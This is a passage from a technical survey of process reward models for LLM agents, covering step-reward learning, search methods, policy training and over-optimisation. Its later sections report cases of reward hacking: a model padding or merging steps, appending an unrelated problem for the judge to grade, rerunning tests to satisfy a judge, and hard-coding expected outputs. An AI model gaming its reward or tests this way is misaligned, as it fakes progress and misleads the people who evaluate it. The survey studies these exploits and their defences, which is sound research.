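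In large environments, a discriminator estimates the ratio. This resembles GAIL, but it uses the agent's own successes instead of expert runs, and the set of successes grows as the agent improves. *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification* (Wu and Cao, 2025) also trains a discriminator, which rewards behaviour that differs from past failures.

Tsao and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, any policy that maximises their reward also maximises the outcome reward. If a step was part of a successful run, the agent can complete the task from there by repeating the rest of that run. Every step of that run earns at least the minimum extra reward, and finishing also earns the outcome reward, so the agent never gets more reward by switching to a path that fails.

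If all the runs come from one policy, then by Bayes' rule the ratio equals the odds of success after the step divided by the odds at the start. The ratio therefore measures value, but the method uses it as a one-step reward. An agent might then collect that reward repeatedly by standing in front of the cabinet with a hot cup. The theorem rules this out by using separate frequencies for each time step, but the experiments use one discriminator for all steps. Still, unfinished runs count as failures, so later updates should make waiting less rewarding.

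The experiments involved robots handling objects. With a pretrained model of 3.3 billion parameters, the method needed about half as many environment steps as training on outcomes alone to reach 90% success on four simulated tasks. On three tasks with a real robot arm, it exceeded 80% success, while training on outcomes alone led to no improvement on two of them. It also did better in simulated kitchens than a method that, like T-REX, fits step rewards to a ranking of whole runs.

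Failures contributed to the gain. The more failed runs Tsao and colleagues replaced with successful ones in the discriminator's negative set, the more slowly a simulated robot learned.

The method hasn't been tested on language-model agents. Once an agent has taken the wrong object, every later history includes that mistake, and the discriminator may give all the following steps a low score. It can learn to recognise a good recovery only if enough of the successful runs contain one.

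### Combining several imperfect agents

Two agents may have the same overall success rate even though one is good at heating tasks and the other at cooling tasks. Ranking them by that rate produces a tie, so T-REX has nothing to learn from the ranking.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use a limit on how bad each agent is. For agent $k$, they keep only the rewards $r$ that satisfy

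$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \leq \epsilon_k$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is a policy's expected return under $r$. In other words, the agent must come within $\epsilon_k$ of the best possible policy. Combining these conditions for all agents can only shrink the set of possible rewards. With enough variety among the agents, it can exclude every reward under which the truly best policy would do badly, even if none of the agents is close to that policy.

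Kim and colleagues tested this in a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far the best policy under the learned reward fell short of optimal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this error fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum-entropy IRL. They also proved that maximum-entropy and ranking-based methods can both retain a fixed error in cases where the error of the new method becomes arbitrarily small.

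In a test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, each of five demonstrators used one arithmetic tool correctly and made mistakes with the other four. The learned reward model scored a perfect answer above a nearly perfect one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than guessing, because it learned to reward the demonstrators' common mistakes. The language model wrote each sequence of tool calls in a single reply, so the test didn't include feedback from an environment.

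As in other forms of IRL, a constant reward passes every test, so Kim and colleagues choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a known poor policy. They also need the limits $\epsilon_k$, which are easy to estimate with a success check, since an agent that solves 70% of its tasks can be at most 0.3 below the best possible success rate. Without a success check, they suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring validation performance, which again requires some way to measure success.

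## Using the reward model to choose actions and train the agent

A process reward model (PRM), however it was trained, is a function that takes a history and a proposed action and returns a score. Developers can use the scores to pick among several proposed actions without changing the agent, or to train the agent to propose high-scoring actions.

Small improvements per turn add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 12 turns, any bad action makes the run fail, and the turns are independent. An agent whose actions are good 90% of the time succeeds in $0.9^{12}$ = 28% of its runs, and at 98% it succeeds in 78%. Real tasks are usually more forgiving, since an agent that picks up the wrong mug can put it back, so the gain will often be smaller.

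This requires an accurate PRM. If the 90% agent drafts two actions per turn, both are good 81% of the time, both are bad 1% of the time, and the PRM's choice matters in the other 18%. A PRM that picks the good draft in 80% of those cases raises the share of good actions to 95.4% and the success rate to 57%. To raise the share of good actions to 98%, the PRM would have to pick the good draft in 94% of those cases.

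### Turns, whole runs and beams

Best-of-N at each turn works in a single live environment without copies or resets, because the environment executes only the chosen action. But the agent can't go back and try a rejected action if the chosen one turns out badly.

Best-of-N over whole trajectories needs N copies of the environment or a reset after each run. It requires only an outcome reward model (ORM), and judging a finished run is usually easier than judging one step. However, it can succeed only if at least one run does. In the 12-turn example, five runs include a success 81% of the time, which is the limit even with a perfect reward model. Choosing among five drafts at each turn uses the same total of 60 drafts, and with a perfect process reward model (PRM) the agent would almost never fail. With a weak PRM, choosing at each turn can do worse than choosing among whole runs, because the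 PRM has to choose well 12 times instead of once.

Beam search keeps $K$ partial trajectories and extends them one action at a time. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) writes the update as

$$\mathcal{F}_{t+1} = \operatorname{TopK}\Big(\bigcup_{z \in \mathcal{F}_t} \operatorname{Succ}(z);\, S\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{F}_t$ is the set of trajectories kept at turn $t$, $\operatorname{Succ}(z)$ contains the one-action extensions of $z$, and $S$ is the score. Keeping five trajectories and drafting five actions for each takes 25 drafts per turn, or 300 over 12 turns. Each kept trajectory also needs its own environment. If two of the kept actions start from the same history, the experimenter has to copy the environment at that point or replay the earlier commands in a new one.

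| Method | Environment needed | If actions are irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N at each turn | One, without resets | Executes only the chosen action, which may still be wrong |
| Best-of-N over whole runs | N copies, or a reset between runs | Unsafe, because the rejected runs have already acted |
| Beam search | A copy or a replay at any turn | Unsafe, because abandoned branches have already acted |

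### Searching around irreversible actions

Most actions on a website are harmless, so an agent can search among those and treat the others separately. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) does this with best-first search, which keeps a list of untried actions from every page visited so far and normally tries the most promising one next.

To try an action from an earlier page, the agent must first return to that page. WebOperator jumps to the nearest earlier page it can reload from its URL, then repeats the remaining clicks in a second browser tab. Before each click, it compares the page with a saved copy and gives up if they differ. The original tab stays unchanged until the whole replay succeeds.

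Dihan and colleagues call an action destructive if it changes lasting data, for example by submitting a form or deleting an item. WebOperator postpones these actions and keeps only the highest-scoring one on its list. Before clicking an element, it predicts from the element's type and label whether the click will be destructive. Afterwards, it checks which requests the browser sent, because some types of request usually change data on the server. After confirming a destructive action, it discards all earlier pages and starts a new search from the current one.

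With GPT-4o as the agent, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the web tasks in the WebArena benchmark. Its safeguards reduce the risk of harm but don't eliminate it. The check on browser requests comes too late to prevent harm, and the check before a click normally treats links as safe, so it could miss a link that logs the user out.

### Which kind of search works better

*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) compared all three methods on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and work with files. The agent, GPT-4.1, sampled four candidates at a time, and a prompted language model either compared them side by side or scored each one separately. With a single attempt at each question and no search over candidates, the agent solved 55.8%.

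| Search | Side-by-side comparison | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 over whole runs | 63.0 | 59.4 |
| Best-of-4 at each turn | 58.8 | 56.4 |
| Beam search | 57.0 | 53.9 |

Choosing among whole runs worked best, with 12 more correct answers than a single attempt. The OPPO team also concludes that choosing at each turn helps most on complex tasks, because it scored highest on GAIA's hardest level. But that level has only 26 questions, and choosing at each turn beat whole-run selection by two. In every case, scoring candidates separately was less useful than comparing them. This is a concern for PRMs, which normally score each action separately. However, the judge had no training on the agent's trajectories, so a trained PRM might do better.

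Experiments by Xi and colleagues with a trained PRM allow a comparison of beam search and best-of-n over whole runs at equal numbers of drafted actions. Both 4×4 beam search and best-of-16 draft 16 actions per turn, while 8×8 beam search and best-of-64 draft 64. On WebShop, beam search scored higher at both sizes, 72.5 to 69.0 with 16 actions and 76.0 to 74.0 with 64. In the grid world BabyAI, it scored lower at both sizes, 89.6 to 91.4 and 89.8 to 94.4. With about 100 queries per task, these differences don't establish that either method is better in general.

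Beam search needs a reward model that can score unfinished runs. When Xi and colleagues used an outcome reward model (ORM) to guide beam search for a 0.5-billion-parameter WebShop agent, its success rate fell from 30.5% without search to 19.5% with 2×2 search and 8.0% with 8×8 search.

### Guiding an agent on unfamiliar tasks

A reward model would be more useful if it also worked in environments it had not been trained on. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, tested this with an unchanged Llama-3-8B agent on nine tasks. Their reward models learned from WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and the other six tasks were new to them. They compared three designs:

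- **Explicit.** A model learns to predict state values that a tree search has estimated. Xia and colleagues left out states with fewer than three visits because their estimates were unreliable.
- **Implicit.** A language model learns from the final rewards of 16 runs per task, and its probabilities provide the step scores, much as in iStar.
- **Judge.** A language model without reward training reads five finished runs and picks the best.

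The table compares a single greedy run, in which the agent always writes the most probable next token, with choosing among five runs. The last column shows beam search that keeps five trajectories and drafts five actions for each. Most tasks give partial credit. (The average for the six new tasks follows from the scores and the numbers of test tasks.)

| Task (number of tests) | Greedy | Explicit | Implicit | Judge | Explicit, beam |
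|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (112) | 52.1 | 70.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 71.2 |
| Text adventures (20) | 22.5 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 20.3 | 29.1 |
| Planning games (60) | 37.7 | 33.3 | 26.0 | 22.9 | 41.4 |
| Maze (25) | 52.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| Looking up information (60) | 76.1 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 | 79.3 |
| To-do lists and spreadsheets (40) | 41.6 | 43.9 | 38.8 | 41.9 | 40.6 |
| Average of the six new tasks | 50.7 | 60.5 | 52.6 | 52.9 | 60.6 |
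| Average of all nine tasks | 52.7 | 61.5 | 54.7 | 52.1 | 63.3 |

The explicit model carried over to new tasks, with a gain of almost ten points. About two thirds of that gain came from BabyAI, which Xia and colleagues describe as similar to ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The average gain on the other five new tasks was about five points. Beam search scored almost no higher than best-of-5 on the new tasks, so its higher overall average comes from the three environments the model had trained on.

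The experiment has no baseline that chooses a run at random. In the planning games, all three ways of choosing among five runs did worse than the single greedy run, perhaps because the sampled runs were worse on average. If so, the reward models contributed more than the comparison with greedy runs suggests.

Xia and colleagues also used the explicit model, trained on an 8B agent's runs, to guide other agents. It raised the average score of Llama-3-70B from 62.4 to 74.9 and that of Qwen2.5-14B from 52.1 to 59.3. But Qwen's score for looking up information fell from 80.0 to 48.3, so a reward model that raises an agent's average score can still make it worse at some tasks.

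For an agent already trained on expert runs, completing five attempts per game and keeping the one the explicit model scored highest raised ALFWorld success from 71.6% to 94.8%. Xia and colleagues compare this with specialised agents, the best of which reached 82.8%, but most of those agents had only one attempt per game.

### Updating the policy

Search uses extra computation on every task, while training uses it once. Choudhury combined the two, using a PRM both to train a policy and to choose among its drafts.

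Choudhury's policy update maximises the PRM's score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the previous round's policy, $\pi_{i-1}$. The ideal solution has a simple form:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{i-1}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q_\phi(s,a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the previous policy is equally likely to go to the sink, which the PRM scores 0.75, or take the mug, which the PRM scores 0.2. At $\beta = 0.5$, the update multiplies the odds of going to the sink by $e^{0.55/0.5} \approx 3$, so the agent goes there 75% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, it goes there 99.6% of the time. A small $\beta$ is therefore appropriate only if the PRM is reliable.

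Choudhury measures the drift from $\pi_{i-1}$, whose rollouts trained the PRM, rather than from the first policy, which was trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This keeps the PRM's scores reliable and lets improvements accumulate. If the scores stayed the same, the odds in the example would be 3 to 1 after one round, 9 to 1 after two and 27 to 1 after three. With the SFT policy as the permanent reference, they would stay at 3 to 1.

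The update needs no environment, because the agent writes new replies to recorded histories and the PRM scores them, but the replies are never executed. The effects of the agent's changed behaviour appear only in the next round of rollouts, which is another reason to keep each change small. The penalty doesn't fully prevent over-optimisation, in which the PRM's scores keep rising while the agent's actual success rate falls.

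### Online DPO and PPO

Choudhury lists online direct preference optimisation (DPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as ways to carry out this update and uses online DPO, in which the PRM ranks two of the agent's replies to the same history. Only the ranking matters, so scores of 0.75 and 0.74 have the same effect as 0.75 and 0.2. This makes the method insensitive to the scale of the scores, but a tiny error in the PRM can reverse the ranking and affect training as much as a large one. If the PRM always prefers the same reply, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy moves further towards that reply, even past the ideal solution above.

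PPO uses the size of the scores. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) describes a version that assigns each turn's reward to the turn's last token. A learned value function then spreads the credit over earlier tokens, including those in earlier turns, and the loss excludes text from the environment.

Because this version adds up rewards across turns, using action values as turn rewards would favor agents that take longer. An agent that makes no progress for ten turns, with a 70% chance of success at each, would collect 7, while one that finishes immediately would collect about 1. To avoid this, the developer can treat each turn as a separate one-step task, as Choudhury does, or reward only the change in value from one turn to the next. Xi and colleagues avoid the problem by using only the final step's score.

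Neither Choudhury nor Wang and Ammanabrolu compare online DPO with PPO using the same PRM. Wang and Ammanabrolu do compare PPO with two methods that have no learned value function, RLOO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), on text games, using the games' own rewards. The table shows the success rates.

| Game and model | Untrained | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 1.5B | 15 | 88 | 51 | 18 |
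| Harder, 1.5B | 1 | 59 | 0 | 2 |
| Simple, 7B | 65 | 98 | 97 | 79 |
| Harder, 7B | 28 | 72 | 47 | 36 |

PPO had the best result in every row, although its lead almost disappeared when the larger model played the simple games. In their closing advice, Wang and Ammanabrolu rank both PPO and GRPO above RLOO, but GRPO did worse than RLOO in three of these four tests.

More frequent rewards did not always help PPO. In another set of games, a 7B model solved 29% before training. After PPO training, it solved 41% with a reward about every ten steps, 29% with one about every three steps, and 58% with one at almost every step. With RLOO, it solved 35% with the rarest rewards and 55% at both higher frequencies. PPO's drop at the middle frequency suggests that results depend on what the intermediate rewards are given for, as well as how often they come.

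### Step scores with and without the outcome

In Choudhury's AgentPRM, the environment's grade affects the policy only through the PRM's labels, so if the PRM is wrong about an action, the update has no other information to correct the error. iStar also uses the outcome directly, by adding the whole run's advantage to each step's. On WebShop, iStar beat training on outcome rewards alone, but Liu and colleagues don't report results for a version trained on step scores alone.

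Adding the outcome reward to the PRM's step scores penalizes an agent that keeps failing, even if the PRM scores its individual steps highly. The paper overstates this effect when it describes the combination as making credit for a step depend on final success, because a high enough step score can still outweigh the penalty for a failed run.

iStar also limits changes to the policy differently. It has no KL penalty and uses PPO's clipped objective:

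$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the new probability of an action divided by its old one and $A$ is the combined advantage. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good action gets no further push once its probability has risen from 0.30 to 0.36. Since $\rho$ covers a whole turn, small changes to many tokens add up. In a 100-token reply, making each token 0.2% more probable is enough to reach the limit.

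rePIRL provides the closest test of using learned rewards without outcomes. On one set of mathematics problems, using its learned reward alone gave a score only four points lower than using the outcome reward.

Wang and Ammanabrolu found a much larger gap when they trained a model to repair software. Rewarding the model for the share of real tests its program passed raised its score from 4% to 22%. Rewards based on tests written by two language models led to 7.2% and 9.3%. They conclude that developers should rely on real tests rather than reward models, but the result is weak evidence about PRMs trained on the agent's own successes and failures, because neither language model was trained that way. The comparison also favoured the real tests, because the agent's score was the share of tests passed, which that reward measured directly. A reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise led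 to only 4.2%, so a correct reward can still be too rare to learn from.

### Speeding up and stabilising training

In the first round of AgentPRM, the success rate only started to rise quickly after more than 500 training steps, and it levelled off at 73.9%. Choudhury tried three changes to the procedure.

**Starting from the expert's states.** Taking half the histories in the policy update from an expert's runs raised the peak to 82%. Choudhury calls this a reset, but online DPO needs only the text of the history, so the environment doesn't have to be put into those states. The agent drafts its own replies instead of copying the expert's next action, and the same PRM as before ranks them. This PRM had learned from the first policy's runs, so it also had to score actions in states that policy may rarely have reached. The improvement suggests that it generalised well enough. The method still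 requires expert data.

**Prompting the agent to explore.** During the policy update, Choudhury added an instruction to the prompt telling the agent to form a strategy, such as a guess about where the object might be, and to explore different possibilities. The agent might then guess in one reply that the cup is in the sink and in another that it is in a cabinet, which gives the PRM different replies to choose between. Choudhury trained the agent with the original prompt, so it learned to produce the better replies without the extra instruction. Success peaked at 84%, and this method needs no expert data.

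The difference between 84% and 82% is only two or three games out of 134, so the results don't show that prompting is better than using expert states. But prompting is the natural one to try first, since it did about as well and requires only a few lines of text. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the peaks of training curves.

**Shaping the labels with a reference policy.** This was Choudhury's remedy for the noisy PRM trained on only 10,000 rollouts, with which success fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. It mixes each label with an advantage from a second policy, $\mu$, which solved 65.0% of the games:

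$$\hat{Q}_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{Q}^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\,A^\mu(s,a)$$

$$A^\mu(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V^\mu(s') - V^\mu(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. At $\alpha = 0$ the labels stay as they were, and at $\alpha = 1$ the agent learns only from the reference policy's values. Choudhury used 0.5.

Suppose one unlucky rollout gives going to the sink the label 0, and one lucky rollout gives taking the mug the label 1. The reference policy's chance of success is 0.5 now, 0.6 after going to the sink and 0.3 after taking the mug, so with no discount the two advantages are 0.1 and −0.2. The shaped labels are

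$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05 \quad \text{(sink)}$$
$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-0.2) = 0.40 \quad \text{(mug)}$$

The ranking is still wrong, but the mug's lead has shrunk from 1 to 0.35, so a few better samples from similar states could correct it.

With shaping, success rose steadily to 82.0%, above the reference policy's 65.0%. The agent can outperform the reference policy because half of each PRM label still comes from the agent's own results. Within a state, $V^\mu(s)$ is the same for every action, so shaping ranks actions by the average of their values under the two policies. This could mislead the agent if an action is good for it but bad for the reference policy, for instance because only the agent has learned to use the microwave.

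Shaping works with a mediocre reference policy, but it needs a lot of that policy's data. Choudhury estimated $V^\mu$ from 70,000 of the reference policy's rollouts, while the agent's own labels came from 10,000. The experiment therefore shows that old rollouts can make up for a shortage of new ones, but it doesn't show that 10,000 rollouts are enough without them. A team with no old rollouts could use the same effort to collect 80,000 from its own agent, but Choudhury didn't compare that option with shaping.

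## Checking whether the reward model still tracks success

Choosing actions with a reward model and training on its scores both assume that a higher score means a better chance of success. Both also make that assumption less reliable, because they favour whatever the model scores highest, including actions it overrates. *Over-optimisation* begins when the learned reward keeps rising while real success stalls or falls. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the agent earns the extra reward through behaviour that doesn't help with the task.

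### How the score and success come apart

Suppose an agent drafts 16 actions, each with a 60% chance of success, and the PRM scores each one with a random error of about 0.1. The highest of the 16 scores will average about 0.78, but the action with that score still has a 60% chance of success, so random errors like these inflate the score without reducing the chance of success.

The harm comes from bad actions that the PRM overrates. If one draft in 20 is a bad action that the PRM wrongly scores highest, an agent that drafts only one action takes it 5% of the time, and an agent that picks the highest-scoring of 16 drafts takes it 56% of the time. Training has a similar effect because each update makes the overrated action more common.

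Choudhury names two causes. The policy may drift too far from the behaviour in the PRM's training data, or the PRM may have learned from too few rollouts to generalise well. The causes are hard to separate in practice, because a PRM trained on few rollouts is reliable over a narrower range of behaviour, which the policy leaves sooner.

In an ALFWorld experiment with a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts, Choudhury tracked the policy's success rate and the PRM's score on validation data during the policy update. After 400 training steps, the success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the PRM's score kept rising. On 134 games, that would be 16 fewer successes. Measuring from the peak exaggerates the fall somewhat, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

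Choudhury set out to compare 10,000 rollouts with 70,000 but reports these two curves only for 10,000. The experiment therefore demonstrates over-optimisation but doesn't show that more data would have prevented it.

Choudhury also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require measuring success, and trained several PRMs on different parts of the data. If the models in such an ensemble make different mistakes, an exploit of one shouldn't raise the scores from the others. But all the scores rose. The models had learned from rollouts of the same policy, so they probably lacked examples of the same behaviour. Choudhury doesn't report how far apart the scores were, and a widening gap might still have been a useful signal.

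### Deciding when to stop

Success can fall during training, as StepAgent's WebShop scores did after a few iterations. If the learned reward can't show the decline, someone has to measure success during training, even when the training method doesn't use it. InversePRM, for example, learns without outcome rewards but returns the policy that did best on validation data.

A team without an automatic check could have a person grade a sample of runs from each saved version of the agent. This takes far less work than grading every training run, but the sample can't be very small. With 50 graded runs per version, a fall from 82% to 70% is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so the team would often miss it. With 200 runs, the same fall is about 2.8 times its standard error. Using the same tasks for every version reduces the noise further.

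The check should also be independent of the training reward, because an agent that has learned to exploit a grader during training will probably exploit the same grader in a test.

### The same fault in search

Search can over-optimise a reward model without changing the agent. The table gives more of Xi and colleagues' results for beam search with a 0.5-billion-parameter agent, including those for the ORM that did badly on WebShop. The widths correspond to 4, 16 and 64 drafted actions per turn.

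| Reward model and task | 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORM, WebShop | 19.5 | 18.5 | 8.0 |
| Value-only model, WebShop | 30.0 | 50.0 | 57.5 |
| Xi's AgentPRM, WebShop | 30.5 | 51.5 | 62.5 |
| ORM, TextCraft | 25.7 | 24.7 | 27.8 |
| ORM, BabyAI | 73.8 | 74.9 | 78.8 |

On WebShop, widening the search improved results for the two models trained to score individual steps, so the problem is the ORM rather than beam search. The ORM was trained on finished runs, but beam search used it to score unfinished ones. The collapse may have happened because a hasty purchase looks more like a finished run than careful browsing does, and a wider search finds more hasty purchases.

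The ORM did not collapse on the other two tasks, or on WebShop with the 3B model, so it is hard to predict from the type of reward model alone whether more search will help. Comparing success at two or three search widths on a few graded tasks takes little effort and can show whether it does.

### Inflating, merging and appending steps

Some of the clearest exploits of step rewards come from mathematics. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Their PRM is itself a language model, which marks each step of a solution as correct or incorrect and then gives a final verdict. One of the rewards they tried combined the two:

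$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct according to the PRM and $y$ is the final verdict, 1 or 0. The model learned to split simple calculations into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later on.

GRPO can amplify the small incentive to add steps. For a solution with one wrong step, going from 19 steps to 39 raises $k/n$ from 0.947 to 0.974 and the reward by only 0.011. But if all 16 solutions to a problem get the same verdict, their rewards differ only through $k/n$, and GRPO divides these differences by their small standard deviation, which produces full-sized advantages.

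Another formula had the opposite effect. It gave each correct step $1/K$ in a solution with $K$ steps, subtracted the average step reward $\mu$ across all 16 solutions, and divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$. The credit for a step was the sum of these values from that step to the end. If every step is correct, the first step gets

$$K \cdot \frac{1/K - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{1 - K\mu}{\sigma}$$

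With $\mu = 0.1$, a solution in one step gets $0.9/\sigma$ and the same solution in eight steps gets $0.2/\sigma$, so the model learned to put its whole solution into a single step.

The most damaging exploit arose when the reward was only the final verdict, without step scores. The model learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the PRM graded that problem instead of the original one. With Rahman and colleagues' two step-checking PRMs, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems dropped to almost zero.

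Rahman and colleagues stopped the appending with format rules that allow exactly one answer and no text after it. To counter inflation and merging, they recommend either penalties tied to the number of steps or a reward based only on the final verdict, not the step scores. With the format rules in place, training on the final verdict alone gave an average accuracy of 41.1% on three test sets, compared with 38% for training on the correct answers.

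A more selective reward, which ignored step scores that conflicted with the verdict on the whole solution, such as steps marked correct in a failed solution, reached 44.0%. Without step penalties, the model inflated its solutions under this reward too, so step scores seem useful only once inflating a solution no longer raises its reward.

An agent has less freedom to redefine its steps. ALFWorld accepts one command per turn, so the agent can't merge a whole task into one step, but it could pad a run with harmless commands such as examining a shelf. A software agent could pad its runs too, and it could also merge steps, because a single line in a terminal can contain several commands.

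### Rerunning a test to satisfy a judge

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem in *Lean4AgenticRL* with agents that repair software and work in a terminal. Their agent first writes a plan with several stages, which the method translates into formal conditions in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. The agent is rewarded for each stage that meets its conditions. Code can check some of these conditions, but a language-model judge must assess the rest.

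One such condition requires repeated attempts to fix a problem and test the result. An agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. Wang and colleagues added a second check that uses code to detect repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar patterns. This check can only subtract reward. If it also added reward for good commands, the agent could increase its reward by issuing more of them.

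The reward for a step combines the outcome $\alpha$ and the stage result $\beta$, each 1 or −1:

$$r = \alpha + w\beta$$

with $w = 0.5$ if the run succeeds and 0.2 if it fails. A step that breaks one of the rules gets −1 or $r$, whichever is lower.

| Run | Stage | Normal step | Step that breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Passes | 1.5 | −1 |
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.5 | −1 |
| Fails | Passes | −0.8 | −1 |
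| Fails | Fails | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The small weights ensure that normal steps in a successful run always earn more than any step in a failed one. They offer less protection when every run in a group fails. The only normal rewards are then −0.8 and −1.2, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the difference between them as influential as a difference between success and failure. An agent that can't yet solve a task therefore has a strong incentive to get the judge's approval. The penalty halves the advantage of passing a stage this way and has no effect in a stage that fails anyway.

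The penalty still worked well in practice. Wang and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, the model solved 56.0% with the penalty and 49.4% without it, compared with 44.0% before training. Training without the penalty increased repeated commands by 66.8%, while training with it almost eliminated them.

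The agent that gamed the judge still raised its success rate by more than five points. A rising success rate doesn't rule out reward hacking, so repeated or empty commands are worth counting too.

### Comparing the remedies

**Retraining on fresh rollouts** corrects the reward model's mistakes. If the PRM overrates storing mugs in tasks that call for cups, and the policy has started doing this, the new rollouts fail and the next PRM learns lower values for those actions. Choudhury found that retraining allowed further improvement after each policy had levelled off, until the third round. Each retraining requires new rollouts and a success check. InversePRM can retrain without the check, but its negative examples also include the policy's good actions.

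**The KL penalty** needs no new data, but it discourages useful changes to the policy as well as exploits of the reward model, and its strength is hard to set well without measuring success.

Penalty-only rewards take little compute and are hard to exploit, but someone has to know the bad pattern in advance and write code to recognise it. They can also discourage sensible behaviour, such as rerunning a test when the first result may have been a fluke.

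**Rewards that depend on final success** remove the incentive to collect step rewards in a run that fails. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, used this approach to train a reward model that can search for evidence before it decides which of two answers is better. The model earns credit for choosing suitable search tools only if its final decision is right:

$$R = R_{\text{final}} + \operatorname{sign}(R_{\text{final}})\,\lambda R_{\text{tool}}$$

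where the sign function is 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise. When Hu and colleagues paid the tool reward regardless of the decision, the model searched excessively. When they removed the tool reward altogether, it searched too little and became less accurate. Doubling the weight $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1 made little difference, so the condition mattered more than the exact size of the reward.

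The drawback for agents is that good steps in a failed run get no reward, although crediting those steps is a main reason to use a PRM. Giving step rewards a small weight in failed runs, as in Wang and colleagues' formula, is a compromise. Both approaches require checking whether the run succeeded.

**Adversarial auditing** trains a separate model to recognise exploits. In Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, one language model, the Hacker, learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A classifier, the Auditor, learns to tell its exploits from genuinely good answers by reading the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker also earns reward for fooling the Auditor, so both improve. The trained Auditor then scales down the reward during ordinary training:

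$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $A$ is the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine. In a test on answers that the reward model scored about equally highly, the Auditor gave genuine ones 0.89 on average and exploits 0.21. At $\gamma = 2$, an answer with the first score keeps 79% of its reward and one with the second keeps 4%.

Beigi and colleagues compared several defences on the same tasks. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. All values are percentages except helpfulness, which is a score. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Gamed code passes the visible tests without solving the problem, for instance by returning the expected outputs directly.

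| Defence | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gamed code | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The KL penalty reduced both exploits but also made the model less helpful and worse at programming. The Auditor reduced them much further with almost no loss in performance. The comparison puts retraining at more of a disadvantage than it seems to, because Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model only once, before training the policy, whereas Choudhury retrains it after every round.

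Nobody has shown that auditing works for agents that act over many turns, since these tests used single replies. It would also be awkward to combine with AgentPRM because the Auditor depends on the activations of one fixed reward model, so each new PRM would probably need a new Auditor. Training the Auditor also requires verified good answers.

The Auditor may not recognise unfamiliar exploits either. When Beigi and colleagues trained Auditors on code gaming and tested them on the other kinds of exploit, or the reverse, detection scores were 0.55 to 0.62, where guessing scores 0.5.

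For an agent in a simulator with a success check, the natural first step is to retrain the reward model on fresh rollouts and use a moderate KL penalty, since AgentPRM already does both. Penalties for specific patterns can come later, after someone reads the trajectories and finds an exploit.

### Testing a reward model on recorded choices

Developers can also test a PRM before using it by checking whether it prefers good actions to bad ones in recorded situations. This takes much less time than running an agent.

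*Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a test for web agents, WebRewardBench, along with a PRM called WebShepherd. Each item shows a web page from a task, the action an expert took there and four rejected actions. One measure, trajectory accuracy, counts a task as correct only if the PRM ranks the expert's action first at every step. If errors were independent across steps, a PRM that is right at 95% of steps would get only about 60% of ten-step tasks right.

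WebShepherd first writes a checklist of subgoals for the task. After an action, it classifies each subgoal as complete, in progress or not started. Complete subgoals count 1 and those in progress count 0.5, weighted by the model's confidence, and the score is the average. If the model is fully confident that one of four subgoals is complete, another is in progress and the other two are not started, the action scores 0.375.

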